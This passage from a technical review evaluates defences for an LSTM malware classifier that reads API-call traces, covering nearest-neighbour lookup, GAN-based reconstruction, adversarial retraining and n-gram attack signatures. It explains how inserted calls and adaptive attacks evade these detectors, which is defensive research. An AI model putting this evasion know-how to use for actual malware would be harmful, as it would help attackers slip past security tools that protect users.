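The miss rates in the last row follow from accuracy and the false positive rate by the formula for balanced data.

| Measure | Undefended | Nearest neighbour | Defense Sequence-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recall, standard white-box attack | 0% | 88.78% | 50.49% |
| Adversarial recall, black-box attack | 0.01% | 56.12% | 57.38% |
| Adversarial recall, random insertion | 77.03% | 40.56% | 97.35% |
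| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 91.81% | 87.85% | 64.55% |
| False positive rate | 0.89% | 1.32% | 3.85% |
| Miss rate | 15.5% | 23.0% | 67.1% |

The nearest-neighbour method has the highest recall of any defence in the study against the standard white-box attack, which barely affects it. The adversarial examples start from the 84.5% of malware that the undefended LSTM catches. The nearest-neighbour system catches 77.0% of all unaltered malware, so before the attack it can catch at most 91.1% of that subset (77.0 ÷ 84.5). If the adversarial examples came from the test set, the attack lowered detection by no more than about 2.4 percentage points.

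The nearest-neighbour defence makes the LSTM more vulnerable to random insertion. The LSTM stops 77.03% of randomly altered malware without a defence, but only 40.56% with this one, so the defence helps even an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier. Rosenberg and colleagues describe all the defences as adequate against random insertion, which is hard to accept for this one. They explain the low figure by saying that the attack adds so many new calls that the nearest training sample is more likely to be benign.

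A defender could fix this failure by treating a program as malicious if the LSTM flags either the trace itself or its nearest neighbour. Recall against random insertion would then be at least 77.03%, and the miss rate at most 15.5%. The false-positive rate would be at most 2.21%, the sum of the rates for the two checks. The study does not include this combination.

Defense Sequence-GAN misses about two thirds of ordinary malware. Its accuracy is 64.55%, not far above the 50% that labelling every program in this test set benign would achieve. It also raises about 116 false alarms on 3,000 benign programs, compared with 27 for the undefended LSTM. Rosenberg and colleagues consider it unusable in practice.

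Even stranger, the system's adversarial recall is higher than its recall on unaltered malware. Before any attack, it catches 33% of all malware, and so at most 39% of the malware that the LSTM catches. After the attacks, it catches 50%, 57% and 97% of the malware in that second group. A malware author facing this system would do best to leave the program unaltered, so the 97.35% in the table is not evidence of robustness.

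### What one inserted call does to the distance

Both methods depend on distance, and the usual distance suits inserted calls badly. Rosenberg and colleagues do not state which encoding they used to measure it. If it was the one-hot encoding that the classifier reads, every position where two full windows differ adds exactly 2 to the squared distance, because one window has a 1 where the other has a 0, and vice versa:

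$$\lVert x - y \rVert_2^2 = 2 \times (\text{number of positions where } x \text{ and } y \text{ differ})$$

In this invented example with windows of six calls, the attacker has inserted one harmless call, GetCursorPos, at the front of a malicious window. This moves the original calls down one place and pushes the last one, NtClose, into the next window.

| Position | Original malware (in the training set) | Malware after the insertion | Benign program (in the training set) |
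|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | socket | GetCursorPos | GetCursorPos |
| 2 | connect | socket | GetKeyState |
| 3 | recv | connect | NtCreateFile |
| 4 | NtCreateFile | recv | NtReadFile |
| 5 | NtWriteFile | NtCreateFile | NtReadFile |
| 6 | NtClose | NtWriteFile | NtWriteFile |

The altered window differs from its original at all six positions, so the squared distance between them is 12. It matches the benign window at positions 1 and 6, so that squared distance is 8. Because the benign window is closer, the defence classifies the malware as benign, even though that malware is in its training set.

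Edit distance gives the right answer. Deleting GetCursorPos and adding NtClose at the end turns the altered window back into the original, a distance of 2. Turning the altered window into the benign one takes 4 substitutions, and no combination of insertions and deletions takes fewer edits. In a real window of 140 calls, one insertion at the front can raise the squared Euclidean distance from 0 to 280, the maximum for two full windows.

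To calculate the edit distance between sequences $a$ and $b$, a program fills in a table in which $E(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ calls of one and the first $j$ calls of the other:

$$E(i,j) = \min\{E(i-1,j)+1,\; E(i,j-1)+1,\; E(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j]\}$$

The last term adds 1 if the two calls differ and 0 if they match. For two windows of 140 calls, the table has 19,600 cells, whereas counting mismatches takes 140 comparisons. Searching 54,000 training windows would mean filling about a billion cells instead of making 7.6 million comparisons, and comparing two whole traces of 100,000 calls would mean filling 10 billion cells. If the defender only needs to find neighbours within, say, 10 edits, the program can fill only a diagonal band of the table, which is about 2,900 cells for each pair of windows.

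The example is a worst case. If one insertion always had such a large effect, the nearest-neighbour method could not have stopped 88.78% of the white-box attacks. The effect is probably often smaller for two reasons. The attack picks its positions at random, so a single insertion leaves on average half the window in place. Programs also repeat calls in loops, and a run of identical calls changes little when shifted by one position. Shifting a window made of 10 runs of 14 identical calls by one would change only 10 positions.

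Random insertion has neither advantage. It lengthens the trace by half, so about 47 of the 140 calls in a window are new, and on average only about the first two calls keep their original positions. The number of insertions may also explain why the black-box attack, with a recall of 56.12%, does so much better than the white-box attack against a system that ignores the LSTM's gradients. The black-box attacker follows a substitute's less accurate gradients until the target misclassifies the trace, which may take more insertions and so change the trace more. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report the number of insertions for each attack.

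Padding may also bias the search toward short traces. The encoding has 314 entries for 314 call types and none for the empty symbol, so a padded position presumably contains only zeros. Such a position adds 1 to the squared distance from a full window, while a mismatched call adds 2. A training trace with just 16 calls would then be at a squared distance of at most 156 from any full window. A full training window would have to match the suspect window at more than 62 positions to be closer than that. Scrambled windows would therefore tend to be closest to short traces, regardless of what those traces do.

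Edit distance would correct the bias towards short traces and handle a few insertions well, but it would handle dozens poorly. Restoring a window with 47 inserted calls can take 94 edits, while even two unrelated windows are at most 140 edits apart. Matching by common subsequence, which a later section covers, avoids this problem because it doesn't penalise extra calls.

### Why the generated sequences fail

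Rosenberg and colleagues blame Defense Sequence-GAN's poor results on the quality of the generated sequences. Some contained a single type of call repeated 140 times, which none of the benign training samples did. This looks like a common GAN failure, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output instead of learning the variety of the data. Samangouei and colleagues had warned that a badly trained GAN would harm their defence on both clean and adversarial images.

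With one-hot distance, the repetitive sequences would do more harm than their number suggests. Suppose NtReadFile makes up 30% of a window. A sequence containing nothing but NtReadFile matches that window at 42 positions, however the calls are arranged. A realistic sequence that isn't aligned with the window matches only by chance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of call $i$ in the two, the expected number of matches is

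$$140 \sum_i p_i q_i \;\le\; 140 \max_i p_i$$

so the realistic sequence can't be expected to do better than the repetitive one, and will usually do worse. The system would often choose the least realistic sequence available. The same bias may have affected the choice of SeqGAN, since the researchers compared the four GANs by distance to real sequences, and repetitive output would have scored well.

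Rosenberg and colleagues support their explanation by pointing to the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies the nearest real sequence instead of a generated one and is far more accurate. They also say its adversarial recall is higher, but this is true only for the white-box attack. They expect the GAN version to be as effective with a larger training set, which their hardware could not handle.

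However, the two methods differ in the number of candidates as well as in whether those candidates are real or generated. The nearest-neighbour method chooses from 54,000 training samples, and the GAN version from 400 generated ones. Even a perfect generator might fail with so few candidates. Running the nearest-neighbour method with 200 real benign and 200 real malicious sequences would test this. If accuracy dropped to around 65%, the small number of candidates would be the cause, and training the GANs better would not help much.

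### The theory of nearest-neighbour robustness

Better data would not remove every weakness of the nearest-neighbour method either. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied how the method behaves as the training set grows. They define a classifier's robustness radius at a point as the distance to the closest input that the classifier labels differently. Their classifier takes a majority vote among the $k$ nearest training samples.

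Their first result concerns a fixed $k$, such as the single neighbour that Rosenberg and colleagues use. Where similar inputs are sometimes malicious and sometimes benign, the robustness radius shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, because more data fills the area with samples of both labels and there is always one with the wrong label nearby. The classifier can still be accurate. If 95% of samples everywhere had the same label, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would approach 90.5% accuracy (1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) while its robustness approached zero.

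The second, more favourable result is that if $k$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d\,n \log n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of training samples, the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible one, which uses the true probability of each label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri acknowledge that this $k$ is too large for practical use. With 43,960 dimensions and 54,000 samples, the expression comes to about 161,000 neighbours, three times the number of samples.

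They therefore propose still classifying by the single nearest neighbour, but first removing some of the training data. The algorithm identifies samples whose labels clearly agree with those around them. It keeps all of these, plus as many others as it can without leaving two samples with opposite labels within a distance $r$ of each other. On three datasets, this beat or roughly matched both the ordinary method and one trained on adversarial examples.

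The theorems assume continuous data, so they apply to API calls only as a guide. Two different windows must differ in at least one call, so they can't be arbitrarily close. The warning about uncertain labels is still relevant because benign programs also do much of what malware does, such as loading libraries or reading settings. If each window takes the label of its whole trace, nearly identical windows will carry opposite labels.

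A simple guarantee does carry over to sequences. Suppose the nearest malicious training window is at distance $a$ from a suspect window and the nearest benign one is at distance $b$, with $b$ larger. A change of size $\delta$ can increase the first distance by at most $\delta$ and reduce the second by at most $\delta$, so the verdict cannot change as long as

$$\delta < \frac{b - a}{2}$$

This guarantee holds for edit distance as well as Euclidean distance. In the six-call example, the original malware is in the training set, so $a = 0$, and its edit distance from the benign window is $b = 6$. Any change of fewer than 3 edits is safe, including the single insertion, which counts as 2 edits. With Euclidean distance, $b$ is $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.46, so the limit is 1.73. The same insertion moves the window by 3.46, which is more than the limit. The guarantee assumes that the LSTM labels the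 neighbours correctly, and it gives little protection against new malware that is far from everything in the training set.

Some researchers expect nearest-neighbour classifiers to be inherently robust. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which lists only four known works on the question, summarises Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that adversarial examples are thought to leave the region where real data lies, and that the area belonging to each training sample extends far in those directions. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on altered digits that reduced a specially hardened network to 0%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours had to produce images that began to look like digits of the wrong class.

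For images, a defence succeeds if it forces the attacker to imitate another class, because a 3 that has been turned into an 8 fools no one. This is not enough for malware, since an attacker can insert calls that make the trace look like a benign program's while the malware still does its damage. The adversarial recall of both methods falls below 14% once the attacker knows about them.

### Neighbours in a network's hidden layers

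*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds an input's neighbours by comparing the values that each layer of a neural network computes, rather than the raw inputs. For an API-call model, this might reduce the alignment problem, since an LSTM can reach a similar internal state whether a call comes fifth or sixth.

At every layer, their method finds the $k$ training samples whose values are closest to the input's and checks their labels. If an image of a panda has panda neighbours in the early layers and bus neighbours in the late ones, the network has gone wrong somewhere in between. The method counts the neighbours whose labels disagree with the prediction and compares that count with the counts for a separate calibration set of ordinary samples. The input's credibility score is roughly the share of calibration samples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. If 60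 out of 750 have at least as many, credibility is 8%. A low score suggests that the input is ambiguous or adversarial.

Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility was below 10% on inputs unlike the training data, while an ordinary network reported 20% to 50% confidence. They also attacked their own method by altering an image to make its first-layer representation resemble that of a sample from another class, and found that the attack often had to change what the image showed.

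Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack than the earlier one by Papernot and McDaniel. A vote among neighbours has no useful gradient, because a training sample either counts or doesn't. The new attack replaces this sharp boundary with a smooth curve, which lets the attacker follow gradients through all the layers at once. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%. The earlier attack had reduced it only to 88.91%.

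Rejecting every input with a credibility score below 0.1 stopped most of the adversarial examples, but 28% still passed, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to raise the scores of their adversarial examples, so a determined attacker could probably get more of them past the check.

They also tested nearest neighbours on the raw pixels. Under the same limit of 0.2, accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14%, though their attack did far more damage when the limit applied to total straight-line distance. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that each layer of a network can magnify a small change, as Papernot and McDaniel note, so the hidden values move much further than the pixels do. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the conflict between accuracy and robustness grows sharply in deeper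 layers. They reduced it by training the network on adversarial examples and adding such examples to the possible neighbours, but the defence then requires knowledge of the attack.

These experiments used images. On API traces, searching an LSTM's hidden states would handle harmless shifts better than searching one-hot windows, but it would bring back the network's vulnerability to the gradient attacks, which work by moving those states towards the benign side.

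### Retrieval and rewriting for text

Some recent text classifiers also use neighbours. *Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* (2025) combines a network's prediction with two searches of the training set, one for texts with similar embeddings and one for texts with similar predicted probabilities. The network's own prediction still contributes to the result, unlike in the complete replacement that Rosenberg and colleagues tested. The method aims to improve classification in general, and there is little reason to treat it as a proven defence against attackers.

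Recent defences for text more often rewrite the input than look up a similar one. In *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025), a language model paraphrases the text, summarises it, or translates it into another language and back. The classifier then labels the new version, and a vote combines the results. The tests covered four standard attacks that misspell words or replace them with synonyms. Because the new text is made from the input, its resemblance to the input doesn't depend on chance, as it does for a sequence drawn from SeqGAN.

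Diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted data, offer another way to do this. A defender hides some of the input's words or adds noise to their embeddings, and the model reconstructs a more typical version, which should disrupt the attacker's choices. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists three such defences for text classifiers and found no published attack designed to defeat them. The survey treats this as a gap in the evidence, because researchers have built such attacks against the equivalent defence for images.

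One reason rewriting could suit API traces is that the defender never runs the new trace, so it doesn't have to correspond to a working program. But filling in hidden positions doesn't change the sequence's length, so an inserted call might be replaced with a more typical one, and the calls after it would still be shifted out of place.

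## Learning from known adversarial examples: retraining and call signatures

Two defences in the main study start from a set of adversarial examples, whereas a defender can merge calls or look up neighbours without having seen an attack. The defender creates the set by running known attacks on malware samples, then either retrains the classifier on the results or searches them for telltale sequences of calls. Both methods are attack-specific, so their value depends on how well they protect against adversarial examples outside the set.

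Results for retraining, or adversarial training, differ between studies. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that adversarial training was the only defence borrowed from image recognition that worked well on malware. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, published the same year, adversarial training had the lowest recall of any defence against the black-box attack. Both results can be true because the term "adversarial training" covers procedures of very different strength.

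### One-off retraining and the min-max problem

In the simplest version, the defender attacks the trained classifier, adds the successful examples to the training set, correctly labelled as malicious, and retrains the network. The network should then stop treating the inserted calls as signs of a benign program.

One round of retraining may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for every call and labels a trace malicious if the total is above 0, and a piece of malware scores 1.0. GetCursorPos has a weight of −0.6 because benign programs use it often, so adding two calls to it lowers the score to −0.2. Retraining on such examples raises the weight to 0, and the old attack fails. But if GetKeyState still has a weight of −0.4, an attacker can insert three calls to it and reach −0.2 again.

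Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build the repetition into training. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $P(x)$ for the set of versions of $x$ that an attacker is allowed to produce, and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The network should minimise its loss on the worst version of each sample:

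$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

The inner step looks for the version of each sample that the current network handles worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to handle it better. The two steps alternate, so new examples always target the latest network. In the toy classifier, training would continue until no call that an attacker can add has a strongly negative weight. The drawback is that the hardened classifier can no longer use GetCursorPos, which was real evidence of a benign program.

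Defenders therefore usually mix in unaltered samples. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, give the combined objective for one sample as

$$\lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is commonly 0.5. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains on altered samples alone.

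### Making examples from discrete inputs

For an image, the inner step is simple because the defender can move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. API calls don't allow such small steps, and the altered trace must still correspond to a working program. Examples that break this rule waste training effort. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that hardening a model against unrealistic changes can also make it more vulnerable to other changes.

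One solution is to ignore the rule during the search. The defender moves the input's embedding or feature vector along the gradient and, if necessary, rounds the result to the nearest real symbol. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the min-max problem to binary malware features, which commonly record whether a program uses a particular API call. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) runs the search from five starting points, each with up to 10% of its features changed at random, so the search is less likely to settle on a weak example. The framework won the AICS'2019 malware challenge, whose organisers did not reveal their attacks to the defenders.

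Another solution is to search only among changes that an attacker could make, as the attack in the main study does. A third is to alter real programs with transformations that preserve their behaviour, which ensures that every example is valid. This takes the most work, since each alteration has to fit the program's structure.

### Retraining in the main study

Rosenberg and colleagues retrained their LSTM once, to see whether adversarial training would work better with a vocabulary of 314 API calls than with the far larger vocabulary of a natural language. When they began, adversarial training was the only published defence for sequence models, and tests on text had given mixed results.

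They generated 14,000 adversarial examples from the training malware, half with the white-box attack and half with the black-box attack. These replaced 14,000 of the 27,000 malicious training samples, leaving 13,000 in their original form. Using a different number of adversarial examples reduced accuracy.

| Measure | Undefended | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recall, standard white-box attack | 0% | 48.32% |
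| Adversarial recall, black-box attack | 0.01% | 12.39% |
| Adversarial recall, random insertion | 77.03% | 99.09% |
| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 91.81% | 91.81% |
| False positive rate | 0.89% | 0.91% |

Retraining had almost no effect on unaltered programs. The false positive rate rose by the equivalent of less than one of the 3,000 benign programs, and the miss rate stayed at 15.5%. But the retrained system would let through about 59% of all malware if every malware author used the white-box attack, and about 90% if they all used the black-box attack.

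### Why recall stayed low

A recall of 48.32% is surprising for an attack that supplied half the training examples. Rosenberg and colleagues do not explain the result. They note that adversarial training depends on the examples used and generalises poorly to new attacks, but the network had been trained on this attack.

The paper is also inconsistent about the stock of adversarial examples. According to the experiment's description, each attack supplied half of them, but according to the conclusion, the defences used black-box examples. If the conclusion is correct, the white-box attack was new to the network, and 48.32% looks reasonable. But in that case the network trained entirely on black-box examples and then caught only 12.39% of them.

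The white-box result may have been modest because the altered traces barely differ from the originals, though this is conjecture. With only about two calls added to a trace of 100,000, fewer than 0.3% of the windows in an altered trace would contain an inserted call. If the network trained on all the windows, it had little opportunity to learn from the insertions. This would also explain why its accuracy on unaltered programs hardly changed. Random insertion changes every window heavily, and the network became much better at detecting it even though the stock contained no randomly altered malware.

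The adversarial examples used for retraining probably contained enough information to catch more of the white-box examples than retraining did. Call signatures, which Rosenberg and colleagues also derive from a stock of adversarial examples, catch about 75% of the white-box examples by looking for sequences of only five calls.

The black-box result may have a different cause. The attack keeps inserting calls into a window until the target classifier labels it benign or the limit is reached. The researchers don't say which model they targeted when preparing the black-box test examples. If it was the retrained network, every successful example had already fooled that network, so low recall would be almost automatic. The recall of 12.39% is close to the 11.16% for an adaptive attack, which deliberately targets the retrained network. The white-box examples, with a recall of 48.32%, would then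 be weaker because they were aimed at the original LSTM.

Results from a group of nine retrained networks, which the next section covers, support this explanation. The group caught 73.02% of black-box examples by averaging the networks' scores, and majority voting gave nearly the same results. A majority needs at least five votes, so the nine networks must on average have recognised at least $\tfrac{5}{9} \times 73\%$, or about 41%, of the examples. A single network that recognises 12.39% must have faced harder examples or learned much less from similar training.

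The choice of 14,000 examples may also have limited robustness. The researchers say that other numbers of examples reduced accuracy, but they don't report how they affected adversarial recall. A defender willing to lose some accuracy might have gained more protection.

Testing the retrained network on the 14,000 examples it trained on would have helped narrow down the explanations. If it missed half of them, it never learned to recognise the attack, whereas detecting nearly all of them would mean it memorised the examples without learning what they had in common.

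### Hardening a commercial model

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues obtained much better results by repeating the cycle of attack and retraining. Their target, a model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product, reads the summary of a sandbox report instead of an ordered trace. The summary has 13 lists, including the files a program wrote, the registry keys it read (entries in the Windows settings database), the commands it executed and the API functions it looked up. Each item appears only once in a list, and adding one doesn't shift the positions of the others, so this model doesn't have the alignment problem of a window of calls.

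The data consisted of 26,200 programs, of which 17,600 were malware from three families. The researchers first determined what an attacker could change in a report without breaking the program. An attacker can add items to any list and replace items in every list except the list of API functions. They ruled out removing items because that would require rewriting the source code.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning then attacks the model. At each step it decides whether to add or replace an item, which list to change and what kind of text to insert. It receives a reward of 1 if the altered report evades detection and 0 if it runs out of permitted changes. The altered reports are added to the training data with their correct labels, the model trains for another round, and the agent attacks again, for 15 rounds in total.

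After the last round, the researchers train a new agent from scratch and let it attack held-out samples. They warn that accuracy on the old agent's examples is a poor measure of robustness, because the model has learned to recognise how that agent makes changes. The same warning applies to the 48.32% in the main study if it was measured on examples from an attack on the old network.

| Measure | Original model | Gradient-based training | Training with the agent |
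|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy on unaltered reports | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so the limits allow extensive changes. The original model often failed after only 10 changes. In a second test, where the model had to name the malware family, training with the agent reduced attack success from 100% to 0.0% with up to 1,000 changes and from 99.8% to 0.5% with up to 2,000. Accuracy stayed at 98.8%. The paper also states that success on the held-out set was always 0, but its own figures for the higher limit are slightly above 0.

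The middle column matters most to a defender choosing how to make examples. Gradient-based training, which produces examples in the model's input space without regard to which reports a real program could generate, had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by the same 0.1 points in both hardened models, so the extra rounds of training probably caused the gain, as the researchers also suggest.

They also used a tool that finds which parts of a report a verdict depends on. The original model relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can easily change. As training went on, files became less important, while registry keys and API functions remained important. In the family test, API functions, the only items the attacker cannot replace, became the most important evidence. The model seems to have learned to rely on evidence that is harder to manipulate, which is the goal of the min-max problem.

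The 0% result does not guarantee robustness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a model resists with probability $p$ if and only if the best possible attacker, using the permitted changes, succeeds with probability $1-p$. An experiment tests only the attacker that training found. The new agent has the same design as the agents that hardened the model, so a different search might discover evasive reports that all of them missed. The study does not test changes outside the permitted set, and its three malware families are a narrow sample. For speed, the researchers altered the reports rather than the programs, and they checked by hand on a few programs that such changes were possible.

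### Training on altered program files

Lucas and colleagues tested whether protecting a detector against one kind of attack also protects it against another. Their static detectors read the raw bytes of a program file, and the main one, MalConv, is a neural network. Three attacks alter the file while preserving what the program does. Instruction replacement rewrites pieces of code in equivalent forms. Displacement moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. The third attack appends bytes to the end of the file.

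Each training batch contains four unaltered files and four adversarial examples made against the latest version of the detector. The researchers tested each trained detector with new white-box attacks on 100 pieces of malware and repeated the tests five times to reduce noise. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Original detector | Trained on the same attack (best case) | Trained on all three |
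|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Instruction replacement | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on random changes gave much less protection than training on targeted ones. Training on randomly chosen displacements reduced the success of the displacement attack from 90% to 78%, while choosing them with the gradient reduced it to 13% in a comparable run. For appended bytes, random training reduced success from 84% to 79%, while targeted training reduced it to 30%. Training on random instruction replacements gave no protection.

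The training examples didn't have to be as strong as the attacks used in testing. Those attacks could make up to 200 passes over a file, yet training a detector on displacement examples made in a single pass cut their success rate to about 30%. Training on files enlarged by no more than 1% also helped against attacks that enlarged a file by 5%. Stronger examples could reduce detection of unaltered malware, which fell from 96% to 17% when the training included files with up to 5% of appended bytes and the detector was set to flag 0.1% of benign files.

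Detection of unaltered malware also fell in the successful cases, but much less. At the same false positive rate, the original detector caught 96.1%. It caught about 95% after training on displacement or instruction replacement, 90.1% after training on appended bytes, and 91.2% after training on all three. The detector trained on all three therefore missed 8.8% of unaltered malware, more than twice the original 3.9%. It caught only 83.8% after 10,000 batches and recovered to 91.2% by 55,000, so a defender who stops training as soon as robustness levels off will miss more unaltered malware than necessary.

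Some protection carried over to attacks that the detector had not trained on. Training on displacement reduced the success rate of instruction replacement from 26% to about 15% and that of appended bytes from 84% to about 65%. Training on instruction replacement did little against the other two. Lucas and colleagues suggest that protection transfers when attacks use similar techniques. Displacement and appended bytes, for example, both add blocks of bytes selected for their effect on the detector. They also tested other file changes, such as renaming sections. The detector trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of the changed files, compared with 23% for the original detector.

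A further experiment used the Greedy method, which finds the bytes with the greatest influence on the verdict and replaces up to 1% of the file with whatever bytes mislead the detector most, even if the program no longer runs. Training on these files lowered the success of the three attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points, but detection of unaltered malware fell to about 86%. A follow-up by the same group, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), starts from the finding that Greedy training was far less effective than hoped. Invalid files like these helped more here than in the antivirus experiment, so they can be of some use, but neither study gives a reason to prefer them when valid ones are available.

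The loss of accuracy on unaltered programs may be avoidable. *RoMA* (2025), a method that uses the bytes of a piece of malware to identify who made it, reports both higher accuracy on unaltered samples and greater robustness than its competitors. All the adversarially trained models in its comparison kept the success rate of one well-known attack below 5%, so a different attack, projected gradient descent, was the harder test.

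Neither the antivirus model nor MalConv reads an ordered trace, so the results apply only partly to API-call models. In a 2025 retest of API-call models on Android traces, covered with pattern matching below, a retrained classifier's F1 score fell by 11.4% as the attacker inserted more calls. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* attributes the loss to altered malware that resembles normal software so closely that training on it confuses the classifier. Here too, the defenders added a single set of examples instead of attacking the model repeatedly. A defender could run the main study's attack against the latest LSTM in every training batch, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not try, because inserting a call into a recorded trace is much easier than rewriting a program file.

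### How adversarial signatures work

Known adversarial examples can also be used to find sequences of calls that are typical of an attack. API calls often depend on earlier ones, as when closesocket closes a connection that socket has opened. An attack that selects calls for their effect on the classifier can break these dependencies, so it may produce sequences that no ordinary program would. Rosenberg and colleagues took the general idea from Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), who detected adversarial examples with a statistical test that compares two groups of non-sequential inputs. Rosenberg and colleagues' method uses the order of the calls.

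An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive calls. Let $A$ be the stock of adversarial traces and $B$ the benign traces in the training set. For each n-gram $g$, the defender calculates

$$p_{\text{adv}}(g) = \frac{\text{number of traces in } A \text{ that contain } g}{\text{number of traces in } A \cup B \text{ that contain } g}$$

The formula counts traces, so an n-gram that occurs a thousand times in one trace still counts once. If the share reaches a threshold, the n-gram becomes an adversarial signature. The defender then flags any new trace that contains enough signatures.

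The main study uses $n = 5$, a threshold of 1.0 and a single signature, so a program is suspicious if it contains any five-call sequence that occurs in the adversarial stock and in no benign training trace. The written definitions require a share "larger than" the threshold and "more than" the set number of signatures. Taken literally, no sequence could qualify, because a share cannot exceed 1.0. An implementation therefore needs to treat both phrases as "at least".

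Suppose a defender has 200 adversarial traces and 300 benign ones. The counts are invented.

| Five-call sequence | Adversarial traces | Benign traces | Share | Signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| socket, connect, GetCursorPos, send, recv | 12 | 0 | 12/12 = 1.00 | Yes |
| NtCreateFile, NtReadFile, GetKeyState, NtReadFile, NtClose | 19 | 1 | 19/20 = 0.95 | No |
| NtCreateFile, NtReadFile, NtReadFile, NtReadFile, NtClose | 180 | 270 | 180/450 = 0.40 | No |
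| send, DrawTextExW, recv, recv, closesocket | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 | Yes |

With the threshold at 1.0, one benign trace is enough to disqualify a sequence, even if the sequence is common in the stock. A single adversarial trace can create a signature. As the defender collects more data, new benign traces can only remove signatures and new adversarial traces can only add them.

The five-call length is a compromise. A shorter sequence carries less context and is more likely to turn up by chance in a new benign program. With four calls, the method wrongly identified 0.5% of the test set as adversarial, or about 30 programs. If all of these were benign, they would add a percentage point to the false positive rate of 0.89%. A longer sequence requires more of the surrounding calls to match exactly, so it recognises fewer new examples. Going from five calls to six reduced adversarial recall by 15%,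 although six had worked best in earlier intrusion detectors.

### What the signatures catch

The signatures raise adversarial recall to 75.36% against the standard white-box attack, 75.38% against the black-box attack and 99.78% against random insertion. Accuracy and the false positive rate do not change. The LSTM labels practically all gradient-based examples benign, so the signatures account for almost all detections of these. The LSTM already detects most random-insertion examples, and the signatures detect about 99% of the rest.

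With signatures, about 36% of all malware would get through if every malware author used one of the two gradient-based attacks. With sequence squeezing, 28% would get through under the white-box attack and 60% under the black-box attack. Signatures are therefore the better choice against an attacker with no access to the classifier, as long as the defender has a suitable stock of known adversarial examples.

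The white-box result also implies that the attack keeps inserting the same few calls in the same surroundings. An inserted call appears in at most five different five-call sequences, once in each position, so an attack that inserts about two calls into a trace creates at most ten new sequences. There are about 3 trillion possible five-call sequences (314⁵), yet three quarters of the test examples contained at least one sequence created by the attack that the defender had seen before. This repetition makes sense because the network's gradient determines which call fits best at a given position, and programs repeat the same short routines many times.

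The equal recall for the two attacks could mean that the stock contained examples of both, as it did for retraining, or that both attacks tend to use similar calls. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say which attacks supplied the stock for the signatures, and they don't report a test in which the signatures come from one gradient-based attack and the test examples from the other. Without such a test, the 75.38% recall does not show that signatures work against an unfamiliar attack.

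The unchanged accuracy is harder to understand. The 3,000 benign test traces contain roughly 300 million five-call sequences if they are of average length, and a single match flags a program. Since the false positive rate did not change, apparently none of the programs that the LSTM had correctly labelled benign contained a match. That would be an excellent result, particularly as the test programs are six months newer than the training data.

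The formula also leaves out unaltered malware. A five-call sequence that is typical of malware and absent from benign traces becomes a signature even if the attack did not produce it. Such signatures should catch some of the roughly 465 malicious test programs that the LSTM misses and so raise accuracy, but accuracy did not rise.

The programs that the LSTM misses may contain only sequences that benign software also uses. Alternatively, the researchers may have removed the malware's own sequences without mentioning it, or reported the LSTM's accuracy without the flags. In the adaptive attack, the attacker checks that no inserted call creates a signature but leaves the original calls in place, so signatures based on those calls should still flag the malware. Yet recall falls to 11.65%, which suggests that few of the flags came from the malware's own behaviour. A defender who adopts the method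 should count its flags separately on benign programs, on unaltered malware and on the same malware after an attack.

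## Voting among several models

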